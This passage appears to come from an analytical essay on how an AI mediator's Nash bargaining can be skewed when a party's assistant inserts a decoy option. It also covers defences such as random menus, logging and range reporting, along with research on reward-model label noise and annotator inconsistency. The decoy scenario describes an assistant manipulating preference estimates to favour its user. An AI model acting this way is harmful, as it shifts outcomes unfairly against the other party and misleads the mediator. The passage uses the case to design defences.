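Suppose Ann and Bob can agree on A, M or B, or end with no deal. An AI mediator uses each person's choices to estimate how much better each agreement is for that person than no deal. It then applies Nash's bargaining rule, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two gains.

| Agreement | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Product | Ann's estimated gain with a decoy | Product with a decoy |
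|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1.2 | 3.60 | 3.53 | 4.24 |
| M | 2 | 1.9 | 3.80 | 2 | 3.80 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 1 | 3.00 |

Without a decoy, M wins. Now suppose that before the mediator makes its estimates, Ann's assistant shows her a decoy, a fourth agreement slightly worse than A in every respect. If this raises the estimate of how much Ann values A by 0.53, the size of the shift in the ventilator experiment, A wins. An increase of 0.17 would have been enough. Bob's gain falls from 1.9 to 1.2, although neither person values any agreement differently. Removing the decoy from the list of possible agreements wouldn't help Bob, because seeing it has already affected the estimate for Ann.

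Multiplying all of Ann's values by the same number would not change which option wins, since it would multiply all three products by that number. This is useful because the scale of a logit estimate depends on how consistently a person chooses, and neither side should gain from being more consistent. If the rule added the gains instead, A would win with 4.2, but halving all of Ann's values would make B win.

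Only an uneven distortion changes the outcome under Nash's rule. Adding the same amount to all three of Ann's values counts as uneven, because the value of no deal stays at zero. If a menu made the no-deal option look worse and so added 0.8 to each of Ann's values, the products would be 4.56, 5.32 and 5.40, and Bob's favourite would win. An assistant that exaggerated how much Ann wanted a deal could therefore hurt her.

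The example assumes that the decoy affects only Ann's estimate for A. The ventilator experiment measured a gap between two patients and had no equivalent of walking away, so it doesn't show that a decoy would have this effect in a negotiation.

### Safeguards

One defence is to take the choice of menu away from anyone with a stake in the result. If the mediator picks the extra option at random, Ann's assistant can't insist on the decoy. But whoever writes the list of possible extras could still bias the result. If eight of the ten were decoys for A and the other two had no effect, Ann's estimate for A would rise by 0.42 on average, and A would still win. Giving less weight to near-copies, as with the cloned descriptions of Paris, could reduce this bias.

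The mediator should also use menus of several sizes. If Ann chooses between A and M both with and without a third agreement on the menu, the mediator can see whether the gap between them changes. If every menu includes the decoy, Ann's answers may be stable and the mediator will not notice the distortion.

An auditor can check any of this later only if the system logs every option it shows, including those nobody chooses, along with their order and wording and the probability of showing each menu. Ann's assistant shouldn't be the only one keeping the log.

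With results from several menus, the mediator can report a range. If Ann's value for A is between 3 and 3.53, the product for A is between 3.60 and 4.24. The product for M is 3.80, so the winner depends on the menu, and the mediator needs some other way to decide. If M's product had been 4.50, the uncertainty about A would not have mattered. Someone who wants to block a decision could abuse this method by insisting on an odd menu to widen the range.

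Developers usually test a reward model by how often it picks the preferred answer, but this test is poor at detecting a distorted gap. Suppose 80 percent of annotators choose A over B, and someone reverses a random sixth of the labels. A still wins with 70 percent, but the estimated gap falls from 1.39 to 0.85. Wu trained two reward models on increasingly corrupted labels and found a similar pattern. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at about 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. Yet with 10 percent of labels wrong, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Tracking the size of the gaps as well as accuracy would help, but a developer would need clean data or an earlier model for comparison.

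Checking whether people answer consistently can reveal other problems. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, in which people score AI answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rate the harmfulness of prompts. They looked for similar items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. The ratings differed by that much in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent). The typical annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37 percent in PluriHarms. If the two PRISM figures cover the same people, those who supplied the most pairs must have been much more consistent than the rest.

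Some of the rating differences in PluriHarms were reasonable, because one prompt was more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. Where the prompts were equivalent, 17 percent of the paired ratings still differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that asked for much the same thing.

Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. The limits of the scale could explain part of this difference, because someone who gives every dangerous prompt 100 will look perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole scale has more room to vary. Filtering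 could therefore remove a legitimate point of view along with careless answers. The researchers say it is still unknown whether filtering would produce better reward models.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or testing the same value with a different item. To detect a decoy, a developer would also have to repeat a choice with a different third option. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would take a lot of resources, and suggest starting with a small set of repeated items.

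A small set of choices may not reveal a distorted gap. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.53 between two evenly matched options at the usual 5 percent significance level, the mediator would need about 230 choices from each menu. A developer can collect that many from a large group of users, but Ann is unlikely to make the same decision 460 times. For one person, it is more practical to agree on a rule for choosing menus before anyone knows whom it will favour, and to test it on other people first.
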